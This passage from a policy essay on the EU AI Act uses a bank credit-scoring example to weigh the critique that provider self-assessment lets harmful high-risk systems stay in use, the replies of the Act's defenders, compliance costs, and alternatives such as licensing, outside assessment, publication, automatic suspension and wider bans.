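Withdrawal also works much better for models that run on the company's own servers than for models whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI, for example, can switch off a model it hosts within hours. Once a company has published a model's parameters, a recall can stop further official distribution but cannot remove the copies already on other people's computers. For those models, almost all the protection has to come before release.

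The Commission could narrow this gap without approving every model. It could ask for the full report 15 working days before release, but only when a model reaches a new risk tier or when the company plans to publish the parameters. Minor updates could go out as they do now. This would delay the companies' most important releases by three weeks, but it would give the AI Office time to request access or order interim measures before millions of people were using the model.

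## The objection that a filed assessment lets high-risk use continue

The bank in the lending example could follow the whole procedure, hold a complete file, and still wrongly refuse 2,820 people a year after its loan officers had reviewed the refusals. Several critics of the Act regard this kind of result as predictable. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Companies can sell and use most high-risk systems without anyone's permission.
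2. The provider itself decides whether its system meets the requirements.
3. The provider may leave some risk in place, and no rule fixes how much.
4. Filing an assessment does not oblige any authority to review it.
5. If neither the provider nor the deployer stops a harmful system, only an authority can, and it needs a reason to act.

Therefore, a harmful system can lawfully stay in use.

No critic sets out the argument in exactly these steps, and some would leave out the word "lawfully".

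### The critics and their versions

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, pointed out that the Commission had adapted its conformity assessment from product safety law. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, report the same scholars' related complaint that the standards bodies are not equipped to deal with civil rights. If so, a provider could follow a standard faithfully and still overlook harm to those rights.

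Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, focuses on what companies decide for themselves. A provider can conclude that its system is exempt from the high-risk duties and start selling it without outside confirmation. If the system is high-risk, the provider itself usually certifies it against standards that companies helped to write. Wachter finds the lack of central approval unusual for the EU. It is unusual compared with medicines, but makers of toys and many other products have declared their own conformity for decades.

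Civil society groups focus on people's rights. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis with EDRi and other organisations, calls the classification of risks a "self-regulatory exercise". It also objects that deployers must list the risks to people's rights but have no explicit duty to judge whether those risks are acceptable or to prevent them where possible. In 2026 EDRi added that the Omnibus had made matters worse by delaying the high-risk duties and cutting back the public register.

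Smuha and Yeung make the strongest case for this objection. They classify the Act as "meta-regulation", in which the law requires companies to run internal controls and the authorities supervise those controls. There is no licence or routine inspection. A provider could declare that it follows a harmonised standard without having tried to, and nobody would know until an authority examined the system. Smuha and Yeung also acknowledge that providers must monitor their systems after the sale and that deployers must suspend a system they have reason to think presents a risk, so pointing to those duties does not by itself answer their objection.

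They support it with evidence from other fields. One study they cite, by Larson and Jordan, compared toy recalls in the EU, where manufacturers certify most toys themselves, with recalls in the United States, which requires independent testing. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. But recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, because a country that looks harder for unsafe toys will find more of them. Each recall also shows that somebody took a product off the market.

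Another of their examples concerns palm oil plantations in Indonesia. Auditors there treated the company's documents as the best form of evidence. When villagers who disagreed with the company pointed to local landmarks, the auditors saw a lack of evidence. A refused loan applicant could have the same problem if she relies on her own knowledge that she has always paid her rent on time and the software company relies on a test report.

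### Testing the argument against the law

Most high-risk systems need no prior approval. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and products, which need an outside assessment. Police also normally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority each time they use live facial recognition in public. No similar requirement applies to systems used in decisions about loans, jobs or school places.

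Self-assessment is also the rule for most uses in Annex III, but Article 43 gives the Commission the power to make outside assessment compulsory. Wachter recommends that the Commission use this power, though earlier in the same essay she wrongly writes that the binding text offers no route to compulsory outside assessment.

Some risk does remain after the assessment, but that alone is not a reason to ban a system. Laws that allow cars, medicines or ladders also accept that some people will get hurt. A rule against any remaining risk would ban the bank's system, and it would also ban human loan officers if it applied to them. The stronger objection, which Smuha and Yeung also make, is that the provider decides how much risk is acceptable.

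It is also true that filing an assessment does not trigger a review.

Authorities can check an AI system without suspecting a problem. Article 79 requires a reason before an authority formally evaluates a system for risk, but the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems, tells authorities to check documents and, where appropriate, test samples. A financial supervisor could ask twenty providers of credit scores for their files without suspecting any of them. The regulation sets no minimum number of checks, however, so a supervisor with few staff might do hardly any. In their opinion on the Commission's proposal, the EU's data protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2021), quoted the duty to make these checks and wondered how the European Data Protection Supervisor could carry it out for AI.

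That leaves the conclusion, which combines several situations that the law treats differently.

| Situation | Is the use lawful? | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| The software company declared compliance but never looked for bias | No, because the company has breached the Act | Someone discovers the breach |
| The company met every requirement, and the bank still wrongly refuses 2,820 people a year | Yes, as far as the Act is concerned | The company or the bank changes its mind, or an authority orders them to remove the risk |
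| The system meets the Act's requirements but discriminates unlawfully against group B | No, because it breaches anti-discrimination law | A court or an authority intervenes |

Harmful use can continue in all three situations, but the Act permits it only in the second, and even then an authority can intervene under Article 82. A complete file does not make an unlawful system lawful. The EDPB and EDPS similarly agreed in 2021 that classifying a system as high-risk does not mean that anyone may lawfully use it, and added that a CE marking does not show that the processing of personal data is lawful.

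The difference matters after the bank turns an applicant down, though it may not matter much to her that day. She has a better chance of compensation if the refusal was unlawful, and an authority can fine a company only for a breach.

The objection is strongest where the Act does not require a filed assessment. Amnesty International notes that the Act does not cover systems that governments or companies develop or use solely for national security. The high-risk duties also do not apply to existing systems that keep their exemption.

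### What defenders can reply

One reply is that the Act bans the worst uses. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann explains the Act's checks before sale by the principles of precaution and proportionality, and it does seem proportionate to prohibit a few practices and attach conditions to others. Legislators can also extend the bans, as they did when the Omnibus added AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. EDRi agrees that these harms are severe but criticises the haste and drafting of the new ban.

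The bans do not help the bank's applicants, though, because the Act allows credit scoring. They show that the EU does prohibit some uses of AI, contrary to what some critics claim, but they do not address how to stop a permitted system that works badly.

Defenders can also point to the fines. Malgieri and Pasquale reply that a company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, and Wachter says the same of compensation payments. How much a fine deters depends on the chance of paying it:

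Expected fine = probability of a fine × amount of the fine

With a turnover of €5 million, the software company would pay a fine of at most €150,000. If it breaks the rules and has a one in twenty chance of paying that fine in any year, the expected cost is €7,500 a year, which will not deter many companies. A recall would cost far more, but it also depends on somebody finding the fault.

The reply that prior approval is slow deserves more weight. A delay of six months would mean 650 more wrongful refusals at the bank, because its loan officers make more of them than the system does. If examiners found the problem with group B and the company halved that group's wrongful refusals, the bank would wrongly refuse 750 fewer people a year. Over five years of use, approval prevents more wrongful refusals than it causes when:

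Chance of finding and fixing the fault × 750 × 5 > 650

The chance would have to be above 17%, or above 35% if approval took a year. Whether approval does more good than harm therefore depends on how often examiners find something important, and nobody knows this for credit scores.

The calculation counts all wrongful refusals equally, so it doesn't show who the delay harms. In those six months, about 800 more people in group A would be wrongly refused and 150 fewer in group B, because the loan officers treat group B better than the system does. An advocate for group B could reasonably prefer the slower procedure even if it led to more wrongful refusals in total.

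Finally, defenders say that regulators lack the staff to approve every system before it is sold. That is probably true, but self-assessment depends on regulators checking the files later, and they may lack the staff for that too.

### The opposite complaint

Companies and some scholars think the Act already demands too much. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that bringing an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, into compliance would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

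A company without a quality management system would pay much more. The study behind the Commission's estimates put the cost of setting one up at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, calculated in 2021 that a small or medium-sized company deploying a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, and that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had helped prepare the Commission's study, objected that such totals don't account for what careful companies do anyway.

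These forecasts are based on a draft of the law, so they are weak evidence of what companies will pay under the amended Act. The estimates differ so much because a medical device maker already has a quality management system it can adapt, whereas a start-up may have to build one from scratch.

At the high end of the official estimates, the software company would spend about €344,500 in the first year, almost 7% of its turnover. If the procedure led the company to halve the wrongful refusals in group B at fifty banks the size of the one in the example, 37,500 fewer people would be wrongly refused each year, at a cost of about €9 per person. The spending would prevent no wrongful refusals if the procedure produced documents but left the model unchanged.

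The fines are also weak compared with the cost of compliance. Maintaining the quality management system would cost more than nine times the expected fine of €7,500 a year. A dishonest company might decide that it is cheaper not to comply, while an honest competitor bears the full cost.

Other critics object to duplication. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued in a 2024 study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, that the Act overlaps with existing rules in sectors such as finance and medicine, and called for better coordination. Smuha and Yeung also cite his observation that developers are moving towards smaller but more powerful models, which could shift the regulatory burden to the companies that use them. Ebers also thinks the Act regulates some areas too heavily and others too lightly.

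The Omnibus met some of these complaints. It delayed the high-risk duties, allowed deployers to reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and extended simplified documentation to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million. EDRi objects that a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its software, which is a fair point about a company that sells to fifty banks. But simpler forms do not necessarily weaken protection, and an authority would learn more from a short table of error rates by group than from a long description of the company's procedures.

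The two complaints are compatible, because a procedure can be expensive and still protect people badly if most of the money goes into records that nobody checks. Smuha and Yeung expect the Act to create a flourishing market for compliance services. If it does, they and the companies that pay for those services may eventually agree about part of the problem.

### Who should have to prove what

The main alternatives differ in who bears the burden of proof, what happens if nobody acts, and how much expertise they need.

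| Approach | Who has to prove what | What happens if nobody acts | What capacity it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule for credit scoring | The provider declares compliance; an authority must find a breach or a risk | Use continues | Inspectors after the sale |
| Licensing | The provider must convince a public authority before the sale | The system stays off the market | Many expert examiners |
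| Outside assessment of all high-risk systems | The provider must convince a notified body before the sale | The system stays off the market | Many competent notified bodies |
| Publication of assessments | The provider must disclose its results; critics must still show harm | Use continues | Outsiders who can interpret the results |
| Automatic suspension after a serious incident | The provider must show that the system is safe to restart | Use stops | Fast investigators and a fallback for users |
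| Wider bans | Legislators must justify the ban | Use is illegal from the start | Investigators who can find hidden use |

Licensing would shift the burden of regulatory delay from the people harmed by bad systems to providers and anyone who would have benefited from good systems.

#### Licensing

Malgieri and Pasquale want to make high-risk AI unlawful until its provider has shown that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They had already called this "unlawfulness by default" in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022). The authority would publish the provider's justification, or a summary of it, and could later require audits and renewals. Fees would help pay for the examiners.

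A licence could also be limited to a purpose. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research in which computers found signs of Parkinson's disease in the way people moved a mouse. They would let a doctor use this inference to offer an early diagnosis but forbid a company from using it to discriminate against people with the disease.

Malgieri and Pasquale give another reason for acting early. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, which distressed some users who had become attached to it. They think the authority was right, but that a check before release could have avoided the choice between leaving a harmful product in use and taking it away from people who depended on it. The financial supervisor could face a similar choice over the bank's system.

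The hardest part is deciding which systems the requirements should cover first. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that they might start with systems that affect more than a million people, but warn that small companies can also sell dangerous ones. The bank alone would take 20 years to score a million applicants. Fifty such banks would do it in less than five months, but by then they would have wrongly refused about 94,000 people, before any review. A threshold based on expected use would work better, because examiners could look at the system before most of the harm happened.

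In the lending example, the software company would have to explain the gap between the two groups to an examiner before the first bank could use the score.

#### Outside assessment

The EDPB and EDPS recommended in 2021 that a third party should generally assess high-risk AI before it goes on the market. They reasoned that nobody yet fully understood the risks, and that outside assessment would increase legal certainty and confidence. They also wanted an outside auditor to check compliance with data protection law before the provider could affix the CE marking. Wachter also supports independent assessment of high-risk systems.

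This proposal would fit into the existing procedure more easily than licensing, since notified bodies already exist and Article 43 lets the Commission give them more work. However, it would leave the decision with private firms that the provider pays, and a sudden extension could cause a backlog like the one Europe had with medical devices. In the bank's case, a notified body could demand the software company's test data and refuse a certificate if the results for group B breached the requirements.

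#### Publication of assessments

Wachter would require regular bias testing and a published summary for the people affected. She would also presume that a system is biased until its provider shows otherwise. This presumption goes much further than publication, because a provider with inconclusive results would fail to rebut it. Results for small groups are often inconclusive, as in the test of 20 young women in group B, so the rule would need to specify how much evidence is enough.

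Publication alone is inexpensive and could help equality bodies decide where to look. But New York's law on hiring software shows that companies can publish bad results without having to change anything. In a passage on general-purpose models, Wachter herself compares reliance on transparency to telling villagers that their well contains lead and leaving them to buy filters. A rejected applicant from group B would learn that the system wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in her group, but she would still be without the loan.

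#### Automatic suspension

Wachter argues that temporary bans, compulsory redesign and recalls would often reduce harm better than compensation. A stricter rule would automatically suspend a system as soon as its provider reported a serious incident, and keep it suspended until the provider had shown that it was safe.

Automatically suspending a system when a company reports an incident would spare people the wait for an authority's decision, which could be valuable after a fatal accident. It would also punish companies for reporting, so some would report less. Suspension can also be dangerous. If software that ranks emergency calls misjudges one heart attack, switching it off everywhere might delay help for many other patients. The rule would therefore need exceptions and a tested fallback.

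It would do little for the bank's applicants, because ordinary wrongful refusals are not serious incidents.

#### Wider bans

Critics want some uses banned outright rather than better assessed. The EDPB and EDPS called for a general ban on automated recognition of people's faces, gait and other features in public places. They also wanted to prohibit all social scoring and the use of AI to predict whether a person will offend, and to allow emotion recognition only in narrow cases such as health care. The final law adopted these proposals only in part, for example by banning crime predictions based solely on profiling. Wachter and Amnesty International want the bans to go further, particularly in policing and migration.

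Their case rests on one argument about accuracy and another about anonymity, and the first may weaken as the software improves. Wachter cites a figure from the campaign group Big Brother Watch that about 80% of matches by live facial recognition are false. This is a share of the people flagged, not of everyone scanned. If a system scanned 100,000 faces and flagged 50 people, 40 of them wrongly, the figure would be 80%, but 0.04% of passers-by would have been wrongly flagged. Being stopped by the police because of a false match is still serious, but better software could make false matches less common. The EDPB and EDPS also argue that people should be able to expect anonymity in public, which a more accurate system would threaten even more.

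A general ban on credit scoring would work poorly, because the bank would go back to loan officers who wrongly refuse more applicants overall. Narrower bans are possible. Malgieri and Pasquale note that American lenders may not use characteristics such as race or sex in their scoring systems, and that California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not allow credit scores in car insurance. A European legislator could similarly let the bank use its score for loans but forbid employers to buy it to choose between job applicants.
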